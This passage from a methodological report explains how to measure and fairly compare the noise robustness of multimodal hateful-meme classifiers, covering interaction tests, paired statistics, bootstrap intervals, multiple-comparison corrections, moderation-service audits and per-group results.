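Text noise did 75% more damage than image noise when measured in points, but almost the same damage as a share of what each channel contributes. So MemeCLIP may just depend more on text, although Tong and colleagues conclude that text is the more vulnerable channel.

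Text noise still does more damage than image noise in some comparisons, though the ratio between the two losses is smaller than when they are measured in points. Averaged over all the kinds of noise in each channel, MemeCLIP lost 2.6% of the picture's contribution and 7.2% of the words'. MemeBLIP2's largest losses were 9.6% of the picture's contribution and 15.9% of the words'.

**Models that expect both channels.** The single-channel scores also have a weakness, because Tong and colleagues left one channel out of a classifier trained on both and did not retrain it on the other. MemeCLIP's image-only accuracy of 48.5% is lower than that of a program that never flags anything, and its AUROC of 0.483 is no better than random ranking. The pictures in PrideMM could still contain evidence of hate, since the rest of the classifier may be unable to use a picture without a caption.

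Other results suggest that the pictures are informative. *MemeTAG* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) reports that image-only baselines built on CLIP beat text-only ones on PrideMM, the reverse of what Tong and colleagues found in their tests. One likely reason is that the image still shows the caption, and CLIP can read some of it.

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, measured the effect of removing images at test time without retraining the model. They compared three set-ups in 27 combinations of model and dataset: a model trained and tested on text and images, a model trained and tested on text alone, and a model trained on text and images but tested on text alone. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the set-ups ranked in that order, from best to worst. Removing the images lowered the jointly trained models' F1 scores by an average of 4.7 points, with drops ranging from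 0.1 to 20.3. The drop was generally larger in models whose layers mix the two inputs closely.

Scoring a model without retraining it therefore tends to exaggerate a channel's contribution and make the relative loss look too small. The correction can be large. If a classifier trained on PrideMM's pictures alone reached 65%, the words would contribute only 9.4 points to MemeCLIP's 74.4%, and the 3.5-point loss would be 37% of that. Retraining a model on text alone would also change the figure for pictures, so nobody can tell in advance which channel would prove weaker.

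The score without retraining is the right one for predicting what happens if a channel drops out, because a platform doesn't retrain its classifier whenever OCR fails. To estimate how much information a channel adds, the tester needs the best single-channel model available. The tester should report which version they used.

**Small contributions.** Dividing by a small contribution makes the ratio unstable and can make a minor change look large. On the MMMU-Pro questions, the picture added only 7.1 points to the accuracy of one model tested by Saxena and colleagues. The model's average relative corruption error was −6.8%, which is an improvement under noise of only half a percentage point of accuracy. Publishing the contribution next to the ratio lets readers spot such cases. If the contribution is within the margin of error, the ratio is better left out.

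### Removing a channel completely

A strength-response curve ends at the point where nothing is left of the channel. Breiteneder and colleagues measured this end point for the text of harmful memes about COVID-19. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for MOMENTA and for their own model, which is designed to handle missing text.

| Text supplied | MOMENTA | Their model |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's text | 52.1 | 54.2 |
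| Text from PaddleOCR | 40.8 | 50.0 |
| None | 16.6 | 51.1 |

OCR errors lowered MOMENTA's score by 11.3 points and the other model's by only 4.2, but MOMENTA lost a smaller share of what the text had contributed. The text had added 35.5 points to MOMENTA's score and 3.1 to the other model's, so the losses were 32% and 135% of those gains. The other model therefore scored 1.1 points higher with no text than with bad text. This small difference may be chance, but if it is real, the system should ignore captions that the OCR software reads with low confidence.

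The systems rank in opposite orders on the two measures, and both rankings are correct. MOMENTA loses more performance, while the other model loses a larger share of its small gain from text. A platform that wants to catch harmful memes should care about how much performance a system loses.

MOMENTA's F1 score of 16.6 without text also shows how badly a classifier can fail when an input it expects is missing. If F1 is an unweighted average over the three levels of harm, a program that called every meme harmless would score about 26. Measured from that baseline, the text added about 26 points, and OCR errors removed 43% of that gain.

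Some studies remove a channel from only part of the test set. This is different from partial noise in every meme, and for accuracy it adds little to the two end points. If a share r of randomly chosen memes has no text, the expected accuracy is

(1 − r) × accuracy with text + r × accuracy without text

which is a straight line between the two. A curve for blur or typing errors can bend anywhere, so a tester has to measure the points in between.

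*Learning from Reliable Latent Prompts for Visual Recognition with Missing Modalities* (2026) reports tests of this kind on Hateful Memes, with text, images or both missing at rates from 50% to 90%. Some methods' scores fell sharply as the rate rose, while the scores of the paper's own method stayed relatively steady. A steady score can mean that a classifier compensates well for the missing channel, or that it never made much use of it. The score on complete memes helps to tell these apart, because a classifier that ignores a useful channel should do worse on them than other classifiers.

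The tester also has to choose what to give the model in place of a missing input. A black picture may not be neutral, because the classifier may associate black pictures with one label. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026), a study of brain-tumour patients, replaced a missing input with the average of that input's numerical representations over the whole dataset. It then checked the results using zeros and using inputs shuffled at random between patients. Meme testers could do the same.

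To measure how a classifier that takes a transcript performs without any words, the tester has to both erase the lettering from the picture and empty the transcript.

### Why a gain from both channels does not prove joint reasoning

MemeCLIP reaches 74.4% with both channels, 58.9% with captions alone and 48.5% with pictures alone. A classifier can gain from a second channel just by adding up separate evidence, so the higher score with both doesn't show that the model understands how words and picture change each other's meaning. Suppose a program gives each caption and each picture its own hate score, adds the two and flags any total of at least 1. It would flag a meme with a caption score of 0.6 and a picture score of 0.6, although neither score would be enough alone.

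The same objection applies to counting the memes that a joint model classifies correctly when both single-channel models get them wrong. *MSCR* (2026) reports such counts for models that combine sound and video. We can tell from these counts that combining the two helps, but not how it helps.

Even the skunk meme doesn't require joint reasoning. A program could score captions and pictures separately and flag any meme whose two scores add up to at least 1. If it gave "love the way you smell today" and the skunk 0.6 each, and the roses and the harmless caption about skunks 0 each, it would flag only the hateful combination. No program of this kind can correctly classify all four versions of the tumbleweed meme. "Look how many people love you" is mean over a tumbleweed and kind over a cheering crowd. Changing "love" to "hate" makes it harmless over the tumbleweed and mean over the crowd. The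 scores of the two captions and two pictures would have to total at least 2 for the program to flag both mean memes, but less than 2 for it to leave up the other two.

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, turned this idea into a test called EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection). It finds the additive program that comes closest to a trained classifier:

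1. The tester runs the classifier on every caption paired with every picture, including pairs that don't belong together.
2. For each caption, the tester averages the classifier's scores over all pictures, and for each picture over all captions.
3. A meme's new score is its caption's average plus its picture's average, minus the average of all scores.
4. The tester compares the accuracy of the new scores with that of the original ones.

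Suppose a classifier scores the two mean memes among the four tumbleweed and crowd memes at 0.9 and the other two at 0.1. The average score for each caption and each picture is then 0.5. All four new scores are 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the classifier can no longer separate the mean memes from the others. If accuracy doesn't drop after the procedure, the classifier's correct decisions didn't depend on joint reasoning about captions and pictures.

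On two sets of questions designed to require both channels, EMAP lowered a model's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% and from 60.3% to 41.0%. Hessel and Lee then tried seven tasks with posts from Instagram, Twitter and Reddit that had not been balanced to require both channels. The best model lost essentially nothing on six of them and 2.4 F1 points on the seventh. Some models that could represent interactions between text and image beat simpler ones, but their advantage did not come from those interactions.

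None of the seven tasks was hate detection. Hateful Memes contains confounders designed to defeat simple shortcuts, so EMAP might lower scores there. PrideMM has no such design, and a classifier could conceivably do well on it by adding up separate evidence from the text and the image. Hessel and Lee stress that an EMAP result describes one model on one dataset, not what the task requires.

Testing 500 memes takes 250,000 caption-picture pairs. This is practical for classifiers like MemeCLIP, which encode each caption and picture separately and repeat only the last few layers for each pair. A large general-purpose model would need much more compute. The picture in a mismatched pair also still shows its own caption, a problem that can be avoided by using backgrounds without lettering.

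InterSHAP is a related measure that estimates how much of a model's output comes from interactions. With two channels, it uses the model's output in four cases:

d = output with both − output with words only − output with picture only + output with neither

If the model only adds up the evidence from each channel, the interaction d is zero. InterSHAP divides the size of the interaction by the combined size of the interaction and the channels' separate effects. If the outputs are 3 with both channels, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, d is 1 and the separate effects are 1 each, so the interaction's share is a third.

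Published shares can be much smaller. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) used a training method meant to encourage interactions, which raised the share from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour dataset and from 1.34% to 2.54% on medical records. Small shares don't prove that interactions are unimportant, since a slight change in output can reverse a close decision. InterSHAP measures output and EMAP measures correct decisions, so their results can differ.

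The quantity d has the same form as the interaction in a noise grid, and the two differ only in sign when the "noise" removes each channel completely and the output is accuracy. *MultiSHAP* (2025) calculates such differences between single words and small patches of a picture. For a meme that the classifier gets wrong only when both channels are noisy, this could help identify which word and which part of the picture the classifier was combining.

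### Flip rates at a fixed threshold

Noise turns some correct decisions into errors and some errors into correct decisions, and the loss of accuracy measures only the difference between the two. The flip rate is the share of all items whose decisions change. In an invented example, noise changes 80 decisions among the 1,000 memes from the first confusion matrix. In that matrix, the classifier caught 120 of 200 hateful memes and wrongly flagged 40 of 800 harmless ones.

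| Meme | Clean decision | Decision with noise | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Flagged | Left up | 30 | New missed hate |
| Hateful | Left up | Flagged | 10 | Corrected miss |
| Harmless | Left up | Flagged | 25 | New false alarm |
| Harmless | Flagged | Left up | 15 | Corrected false alarm |

The flip rate is 8%, but accuracy falls by only 3 points because 25 corrections offset some of the 55 new errors, leaving a net increase of 30. The two kinds of new error need separate rates. The classifier now misses 25% of the hateful memes it used to catch and flags 3.3% of the harmless memes it used to leave up. A different kind of noise could lower accuracy by the same 3 points by causing only false alarms, which would call for a different remedy.

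Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when individual decisions change. Tong and colleagues describe MemeCLIP as entirely immune to back-translation because its accuracy stayed at 0.743. But its F1 score fell from 0.726 to 0.725, so some decisions must have changed. The published figures don't show how many, but they do give a minimum where accuracy fell. When back-translation and common corruptions together lowered MemeCLIP's accuracy by 8.0 points, at least 80 of the 1,003 decisions must have changed.

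In that cell, AUROC fell by only 3.0 points, so an unsuitable threshold may account for part of the accuracy loss. The tester should still set the threshold on clean validation memes and keep it fixed in all cells, because a platform could adjust its threshold for noise only if it could tell which posts were noisy. The tester can then use AUROC to estimate how much accuracy a better threshold might recover.

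Flip rates also don't need labels. A platform can add noise to a sample of its own uploads and count the changed decisions without asking anyone to rate the posts. It would still need raters to find out which changes were errors.

### Worst cells and severe failures

An average over a grid can hide a single combination that causes most of the damage, so Saxena and colleagues also report two other figures. The worst-case drop is the largest loss in any condition. This report calls it the worst-cell drop because it is still an average over items, not the result of a search for each item's weakest point. The severe-failure rate is the share of conditions in which a model loses more than 10% of its clean score. The two figures can rank models differently, since one model may do very badly in a single condition while another does fairly badly in many.

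The table applies these measures to the twelve combined cells in *Rainbow Noise*. The "ordinary" cells are the four that combine typing errors or back-translation with common corruptions or AugMix. Losses are in points of accuracy. *Rainbow Noise* reports a mean loss of 2.9 points for MemeCLIP, but MemeCLIP's losses in the twelve cells average 3.1.

| | MemeCLIP | MemeBLIP2 | MemeBLIP2 with adapter |
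|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, all twelve cells | 3.1 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| Mean loss, four ordinary cells | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Worst-cell drop | 8.0 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Severe failures | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

MemeCLIP has a smaller mean loss than MemeBLIP2 without the adapter over the whole grid, but its mean loss in the four ordinary cells is larger, and its worst-cell drop is slightly larger. Two of the ordinary cells use back-translation, where MemeCLIP's results may reflect a difference between runs, so the ordinary-cell comparison needs a repeat test before anyone relies on it.

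The worst combination of text and image noise can also depend on the metric. For MemeBLIP2, it is typing errors with the fixed pattern for accuracy, typing errors with AugMix for AUROC, and gradient-chosen edits with AugMix for F1. The tester should choose the metric before looking at the results.

The largest measured loss is also biased upwards, because it tends to come from a cell where chance made the loss look larger. Suppose that all twelve cells have a true loss of 3 points and that the measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The worst cell will then show a loss of about 4.6 points on average. To avoid this bias, the tester can use half of the memes to find the worst cell and the other half to measure its loss.

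## Comparing systems fairly and stating the uncertainty

Tong and colleagues call MemeBLIP2 with the text-denoising adapter the most robust of their three systems because it lost the least accuracy when text and image were both noisy. The table gives each system's clean score, its average over the twelve combined-noise cells and the drop between them, all multiplied by 100.

| System | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
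|---|---|---|---|
| MemeCLIP | 74.4 → 71.3 (−3.1) | 72.7 → 69.3 (−3.4) | 83.4 → 81.2 (−2.2) |
| MemeBLIP2 | 75.7 → 72.0 (−3.7) | 75.5 → 71.5 (−4.0) | 82.1 → 77.9 (−4.2) |
| MemeBLIP2 with adapter | 73.0 → 70.9 (−2.1) | 73.1 → 71.0 (−2.1) | 81.0 → 77.9 (−3.1) |

The version with the adapter has the smallest drop in accuracy but also the lowest accuracy under noise. The paper gives its drop as 2.0, presumably calculated from unrounded scores. Plain MemeBLIP2 was more accurate in nine of the twelve cells. The adapter lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and average noisy accuracy by 1.1, so the drop became smaller only because clean accuracy fell more than noisy accuracy.

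The other metrics don't support the claim either. Under noise, the adapter version is slightly behind plain MemeBLIP2 on F1 and level with it on AUROC. MemeCLIP has the highest AUROC under noise and the smallest drop. The adapter version does have the highest accuracy in its worst cell, at 68.8%, compared with 68.0% for plain MemeBLIP2 and 66.4% for MemeCLIP.

The adapter version has the lowest average noisy accuracy with or without the three back-translation cells. The order of MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2 is less certain because it depends on those cells, where MemeCLIP's results may reflect a difference between runs. Without them, the averages are 72.2% for MemeCLIP, 71.4% for MemeBLIP2 and 70.5% for the adapter version.

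Ranking systems by their drop in accuracy alone favors those that score poorly on clean memes. At the extreme, a program that never flags anything has no drop in any cell, although its accuracy on PrideMM is only about 51%. A tester should therefore report the clean score, the noisy score and the drop together. The drop measures how much harm the noise does, but someone choosing a system needs the two scores. If system A scores 80% on clean memes and 70% on noisy ones, and system B scores 76% and 73%, system A makes fewer errors overall as long as less than 57% of the memes are noisy. Plain MemeBLIP2 is more accurate than the adapter version on both clean and noisy memes, so it would be more accurate on any mixture of the two.

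### How far chance can move a score

A different sample of memes would have given each system a slightly different score. If a classifier gets a share p of n memes right, the standard error of its accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For MemeCLIP's clean accuracy of 0.744, the interval is ±2.7 percentage points with 1,003 memes and ±3.8 with 500.

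Both sizes matter here because Tong and colleagues state that they tested on 1,003 memes, but nearly all their combined accuracies have an even third decimal, which suggests a test set of about 500. PrideMM's own test set is about that size. Shah and colleagues reserved 10% of the 5,063 items for testing, which is about 506. *Read as You See* lists 247 and 260 items that appear to be the two classes of PrideMM's test set, or 507 in total. With 507 memes, every possible score between 0.680 and 0.750 rounds to an even third decimal, which would fit 34 of the 36 combined accuracies.

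The combined cells therefore probably used about 500 memes, but this is inferred from rounded figures and only the researchers could confirm it. The usable size of the same test set can also differ between studies. *Improving Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Exploiting LMM-Generated Knowledge* (2025) reports only 472 usable test images in PrideMM, because 361 files in the dataset were corrupted. A tester should state the number of memes in every cell.

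The formula for the interval fails near 0% and 100%. If a classifier gets 50 out of 50 memes right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the classifier could never make a mistake. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents model-comparison software that offers the Wilson interval instead, which runs from 92.9% to 100% in this example.

A "±" in a published table may describe the variation between training runs rather than the uncertainty from the choice of test memes. Shah and colleagues trained MemeCLIP with three random seeds and report a clean accuracy of 76.06 ± 0.23, where 0.23 is the standard deviation between the three trained copies on the same memes. The standard error from the choice of about 506 memes is 1.9 points, eight times as large. Both belong in a report, since training makes a bigger difference for some systems. In the same experiments, an image-only classifier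 had a standard deviation of 2.22 points between training runs.

### Comparing two systems on the same memes

Suppose system A gets 75% of 500 memes right and system B gets 71%. If both systems judge the same memes, difficult memes lower both scores, so chance affects the 4-point gap less than separate confidence intervals suggest.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 330 | 45 | 375 |
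| A wrong | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Total | 355 | 145 | 500 |

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes two ways to calculate the uncertainty. An unpaired analysis treats the two scores as independent and combines their standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The combined standard error is 2.8 points, so the interval for the 4-point gap runs from −1.5 to 9.5, and the gap could be due to chance.

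A paired analysis calculates the difference for each meme, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by √n to get the standard error. The difference is nonzero only for the 70 memes on which the systems disagree. The standard error is now 1.7 points and the interval runs from 0.7 to 7.3, so system A is probably better. McNemar's test uses the same 70 memes. It calculates how often 70 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 45 to 25, which is about 2% of the time.

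The same calculation works for one system's clean and noisy decisions. But to claim that one system is more robust than another, a tester needs an interval for the difference between their drops. Each meme then has four results, one clean and one noisy for each system. The tester subtracts system B's drop from system A's drop on each meme and calculates the standard error of the average difference as before.

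Paired tests need each system's result on every meme, which most papers don't publish. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing at least the difference between each pair of systems, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. Given the correlation r, readers can calculate the paired standard error as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B). In the example, r is 0.65.

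Without such figures, small gaps are hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues compared MemeCLIP with GPT-4 on 100 images from PrideMM. MemeCLIP scored 73% and GPT-4 scored 70%, but the unpaired interval for that gap is about ±12.5 points. The adapter's effect on noisy accuracy is uncertain too. On 500 memes, the unpaired interval for a gap between two systems in one cell is about ±5.6 points. Averaging twelve cells narrows it less than averaging twelve independent samples would, because the cells all contain the same memes. The 1.1-point gap therefore doesn't establish that the adapter makes MemeBLIP2 worse under noise, but the noisy scores don't support the claim that it helps either.

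### Resampling whole memes

Macro-F1 and AUROC aren't simple averages over memes, so the formulas above don't apply to them. The bootstrap works for any metric:

1. From a test set of 500 memes, a program draws 500 at random with replacement. Some memes appear several times and others not at all.
2. It takes all the results for each drawn meme, from every system and every cell.
3. It recalculates the scores, drops and any other figures of interest.
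4. It repeats this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the values for a figure is its interval.

Keeping a meme's results together preserves the pairing between systems and cells. It also prevents the common mistake of treating results from several random versions of the same meme as independent. Five noisy versions of 500 memes give 2,500 results, but these contain less information than results from 2,500 different memes. If a classifier always made the same decision on all five versions of a meme, assuming independence would understate the standard error by a factor of 2.2. Chandrahas cites an analysis of language-model tests in which correct standard errors could be more than three times the naive ones.

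In Hateful Memes, a hateful meme and its benign confounder share a caption or a picture, so the program should draw or omit the whole family of related memes together. Alternatively, a statistical model can give each family its own level of difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that such a model uses a single figure for how much difficulty varies between families. If some families contain near-copies and others contain memes that hardly resemble each other, an estimate calculated directly from the results is safer.

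### Interactions and the worst of many cells

An interaction combines four scores, so it is less certain than any of them. If the four scores came from separate sets of 500 memes, the interaction's standard error would be twice that of a single score, and its interval would be about ±7.7 points. Using the same memes for all four scores narrows the interval, but an interaction usually remains less certain than a drop. Suppose blur changes whether the classifier is right on 50 of 500 memes, and 90 memes have an interaction of +1 or −1. If gains and losses roughly cancel out, the interval is ±2.8 points for the drop and ±3.7 for the interaction. Narrowing the interaction's interval to ±2.8 points would take 900 memes.

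Of the 24 interactions calculated from the grid by Tong and colleagues, 17 are within 2 points of zero, so their signs could easily be due to chance.

Testing many cells also raises the chance of a false alarm. At the usual 5% level, a test of a harmless kind of noise gives a false alarm one time in twenty. With twelve independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Cells that share memes aren't independent, which changes the exact figure but doesn't remove the problem.

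Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm when a tester checks many cells. The tester sorts the p-values, which are the probabilities of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect. With twelve cells, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. If the smallest four are 0.001, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.020, only the first two pass. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the cells it selects. It would select the first three here. Holm's method is better for a published claim about a particular cell, and Benjamini-Hochberg is better for choosing cells to test again.

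The correction for multiple comparisons has to include every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine language models on 14,042 exam questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks, of 0.8 to 1.3 points, were no longer significant. A paired test might have confirmed more of the gaps, but Chandrahas had only total scores and could not run one. With 500 memes, confidence intervals would be about five times as wide as with that many exam questions.

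The largest loss in the grid by Tong and colleagues is MemeCLIP's 8.0-point drop under back-translation with common corruptions. Because this is the worst of twelve cells, it has to exceed about 2.9 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.96, to pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons. In an unpaired calculation, the drop equals 3.9 standard errors with 1,003 memes, which passes easily, but 2.8 with 500 memes, which narrowly fails. A paired test would probably confirm the drop at either sample size, but the paper doesn't give the results for individual memes. Even a statistically significant drop could reflect a difference between runs, which no correction can detect.

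A tester who has both systems' results for every meme in every cell can use a permutation test that accounts for the shared memes. To compare two systems across twelve cells, a program goes through the memes and, with probability one half for each, swaps the two systems' results for that meme in all the cells. It then records the largest gap between the systems in any cell. After 10,000 repetitions, the tester can see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one.

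### Systems trained on the test's own noise

A classifier trained on one kind of noise has an advantage when tested on that kind. It may have learned to cope with noise in general or only to recognise that noise.

Tong and colleagues used no noisy memes for training, so their comparison of the three systems is fair in this respect. However, they plan to fine-tune the classifiers on 10,000 augmented samples made with back-translation and AugMix, two of the seven noise families in their grid. Half of the twelve combined cells contain at least one of these two, so those cells could no longer be used to test how a fine-tuned classifier handles unfamiliar noise.

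The following invented results show how this could mislead. Both systems are equally good at handling noise they haven't met.

| | System A, trained on clean memes | System B, trained on back-translation and AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, six cells with either family | 5 points | 1 point |
| Average drop, other six cells | 4 points | 4 points |
| Average drop, all twelve cells | 4.5 points | 2.5 points |

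System B's advantage is real if a platform's posts contain these kinds of noise, but it doesn't extend to other kinds. Reporting the two groups of cells separately makes this clear. A tester who trains the systems can also leave out one family of noise at a time during training, then test on that family. Outsiders usually can't find out which noise was in a commercial system's training data, so the report should say "unknown" instead of assuming there was none.

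### Thresholds and yes-or-no answers

Two systems can also score differently because their thresholds were tuned on different data. If system A's threshold suits PrideMM and system B's was chosen for another dataset, the comparison partly measures the tuning. Tuning one system on noisy memes and the other on clean ones would be just as unfair.

A fair procedure sets every system's threshold on the same clean validation memes and by the same rule, for example the lowest threshold that wrongly flags no more than 5% of harmless memes. The tester then compares how many hateful memes each system catches under noise and how many harmless ones it flags. Setting thresholds this way requires a reasonably large validation set. Shah and colleagues set aside 5% of PrideMM, about 253 items, of which roughly 129 should be harmless, so the 5% limit would allow only six wrongly flagged memes.

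This procedure doesn't work for systems that answer only yes or no. Their AUROC is the average of the recall rates for the two classes, so it isn't comparable with one based on graded scores either. The classifier in the first confusion matrix caught 60% of the hateful memes and left up 95% of the harmless ones. If its AUROC were 0.85 based on graded scores, it would still be only 0.775 based on its yes-or-no decisions. The result can also depend on the software. On one small set of yes-or-no predictions, Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, got 0.604 from one function in the statistics program Stata and 0.364 from another, because the second gave no credit for ties.

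Shah and colleagues told GPT-4 to reply with only 0 or 1 and left its AUROC blank. Tong and colleagues reported an AUROC for GPT-4.1, which probably also gave only yes-or-no answers. On clean images, MemeCLIP leads GPT-4.1 by 9.9 points of AUROC but by only 0.6 points of accuracy. Most of the apparent AUROC lead may therefore come from the format of GPT-4.1's answers.

The simplest remedy is to convert every system's scores into decisions and compare those. Alternatively, a tester can ask a general-purpose model about each meme ten times and use the share of "yes" answers as a score. This takes ten times as much compute and helps only if the model's answers vary.

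### Lessons from an audit of commercial services

In July 2026, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, audited image-moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They found that simple changes could make all three services classify some unsafe pictures as safe. Their design is useful for testing systems with different policies and output formats.

Alecci and colleagues used each service's own decision on the unaltered pictures as the baseline. They kept only the pictures the service classified as unsafe, then measured how often adding noise changed that decision. This separates the effect of the noise from disagreements between the dataset's labels and the company's policy.

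However, each service then has its own set of pictures. Of the 1,000 pornographic pictures in the comparison, OpenAI's service flagged 912, Amazon's 962 and Google's 985. A service that flags only the most obvious cases tends to look more stable, so this method can also favor a service that performs poorly on clean items. Suppose service X flags 50 of 100 hateful memes and misses 5 of those under noise, while service Y flags 90 and misses 18. Service X lost 10% of the memes it had flagged and service Y lost 20%, but service Y still catches 72 memes and service X only 45. A tester can also compare the services on the items that all of them flagged when clean, and report how many each one caught.

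The measure also doesn't count changes from safe to unsafe, so it can't detect new false alarms. If a service sometimes gives different answers to the same picture, the tester should send every clean picture twice and subtract the changes that occur without noise.

A fair comparison needs a written rule for turning each system's outputs into decisions. OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no flag, but Amazon's and Google's don't. Alecci and colleagues counted a picture as unsafe if Amazon's service returned any moderation label, or if Google's rated a relevant category as "likely" or "very likely". Such rules set a threshold, and a different one could change the ranking. Reporting results for a second reasonable threshold would show whether it does.

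For changes with adjustable strength, Alecci and colleagues used the strongest tested version of each picture that stayed above a minimum similarity to the original, measured with a version of SSIM that compares the pictures at several scales. They reported results for a range of these limits. The limit makes comparisons between services fairer, since readers can see whether a system fails only when the picture is badly damaged. Memes would still need a human check, because a picture can stay similar overall while its small letters become unreadable.

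**A fair comparison uses only categories that the services claim to cover.** The researchers compared the three services on pornography because all of them check for it. They also filtered another dataset to remove every category that OpenAI's service doesn't check in images. They explained that a lack of flags in those categories would reflect missing coverage, and that readers could mistake it for robustness.

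They did not apply this rule to Hateful Memes. They sent all 11,605 memes to OpenAI's service as pictures without a transcript, although OpenAI documents hate and harassment as text-only categories. The service flagged 1,337 of the clean memes, or 11.5%, presumably for other reasons, such as violence or sexual content, so some of these may not be hateful. The results therefore show how stable the service's other decisions are under noise, not how well it detects hateful memes.

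To include such a service, a tester can send it the meme's words as text, which its hate category covers. The service might still miss hate that depends on the picture, and the report should count this as a limit of coverage. Systems that aren't offered for hateful memes belong in a separate table.

### Results by target group

An average drop can hide a large loss for one group. In this invented example, a classifier catches 80% of the hateful memes about each of three groups when the memes have no added noise.

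| Group attacked | Hateful memes | Caught, clean | Caught, noisy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 640 (80%) | 632 (79%) | 1 point |
| B | 150 | 120 (80%) | 117 (78%) | 2 points |
| C | 50 | 40 (80%) | 25 (50%) | 30 points |
| All | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 774 (77.4%) | 2.6 points |

Under noise, the classifier misses half of the memes that attack group C, even though the overall drop is only 2.6 points. The group's name may be one cause. If it is long or rare, a typing error may turn it into fragments that the classifier can't recognise, while a common name may still be recognisable.

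Noise also affects face detection more for some groups of people than for others. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested three commercial and three academic face detection programs. They applied the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at five levels to 66,662 photographs, which produced more than 5 million images, and compared each program's output on the corrupted images with its output on the clean ones. Noise generally impaired detection more for people who were older, looked masculine, had darker skin or were in dim light. The gaps between groups were not generally smaller in the commercial programs than in the academic ones.

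The researchers used Holm's correction because they compared many groups. They also capped the number of photographs from each combination of characteristics so that the largest groups would not dominate. Their tests don't show why the results differed between groups, and neither would a meme test. Memes about one group may have longer captions or subtler insults, so a larger drop isn't proof that the classifier treats the group's name differently. To check whether it does, a tester could put different group names into otherwise identical captions and add the same typing errors.

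Existing datasets make it hard to split results by group. Tong and colleagues describe PrideMM's target labels as naming groups such as gay men or trans women. According to Shah and colleagues, the labels give only the type of target:

| Type of target | Hateful memes in PrideMM | Expected in a 10% test set | 95% interval if 70% are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 1,164 | 116 | ±8 points |
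| Undirected | 771 | 77 | ±10 points |
| Organisation | 298 | 30 | ±16 points |
| Individual | 249 | 25 | ±18 points |

A tester who wants to compare gay men with trans women would have to add those labels. Estimates for the small types can also be far off. A paired comparison of clean and noisy memes is more precise than these intervals, and can detect a big loss even in a small group. In the invented example, suppose noise made the classifier miss 16 of group C's memes that it had caught before and catch one it had missed. The 30-point drop then has an interval of about ±14 points. With the same 50 memes, a 4-point drop would be too small to detect.

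If a group has too few memes, the tester can collect more or average its results over several cells. Otherwise, the tester should report the number of memes and state that the test can't settle the question, since "no significant difference" could be mistaken for evidence of equal treatment. Splitting twelve cells by four groups also creates 48 comparisons, so it helps to choose one or two main ones before looking at the results.

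The split should also include harmless memes about each group. If noise makes a classifier flag more supportive posts about trans people, for example, the share of hateful memes caught won't show it.

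## Fitting the grid to a budget

Four families of text noise and six of image noise, each at three strengths, give 12 text conditions and 18 image conditions. Adding a no-noise condition to each set makes a full grid of 13 × 19 = 247 cells, so testing one system on 1,000 memes takes 247,000 decisions. At one second per decision, that is almost three days. Drawing the random noise five times in every noisy cell would raise the total to 1,231,000 decisions.

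The easiest decisions to skip are those on inputs the classifier has already received. If each word in a ten-word caption has a 5% chance of a typing error, about 60% of such captions stay unchanged, and those memes are the same as in the row without text noise.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) shows how common such repeats can be. It tested four open models on 1,500 questions about photographs, with five text families and five image families at four strengths each. Counting the unaltered text and image, this makes 21 × 21 = 441 cells. Only 384,069 of the 661,500 inputs per model were different, so running each distinct input once would have cut the number of runs by 42%. However, Qwen2.5-VL gave differing answers in 2,997 of 37,842 groups of identical inputs, even though random sampling was off. A tester who reuses decisions should therefore still run a few hundred inputs twice to measure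 this variation.

### A plan in three stages

To save more, the tester has to leave out cells. This plan takes 95,000 decisions, or 38% of the full number.

| Stage | Cells | Decisions | Still unknown afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clean memes and noise in one channel | 1 + 12 + 18 = 31 | 31,000 | All combinations |
| 2. Every pair of families at middle strength | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24,000 | Combinations at other strengths |
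| 3. Three pairs at all strengths, on new memes | 40 | 40,000 | Other strengths for the remaining 21 pairs |

Stage 1 provides a strength-response curve for each family and the single-channel scores needed to calculate every later interaction. Stage 2 measures one interaction per pair of families but leaves 192 of the 216 combined cells untested.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Wan and Wang examined questions that a model answered correctly with clean inputs and under all 40 single-channel conditions. The two Qwen models gave wrong answers in fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions, but 26% to 29% of the questions failed in at least one of the 400 combined cells. Average accuracy can therefore be very high even when many items fail under some combination.

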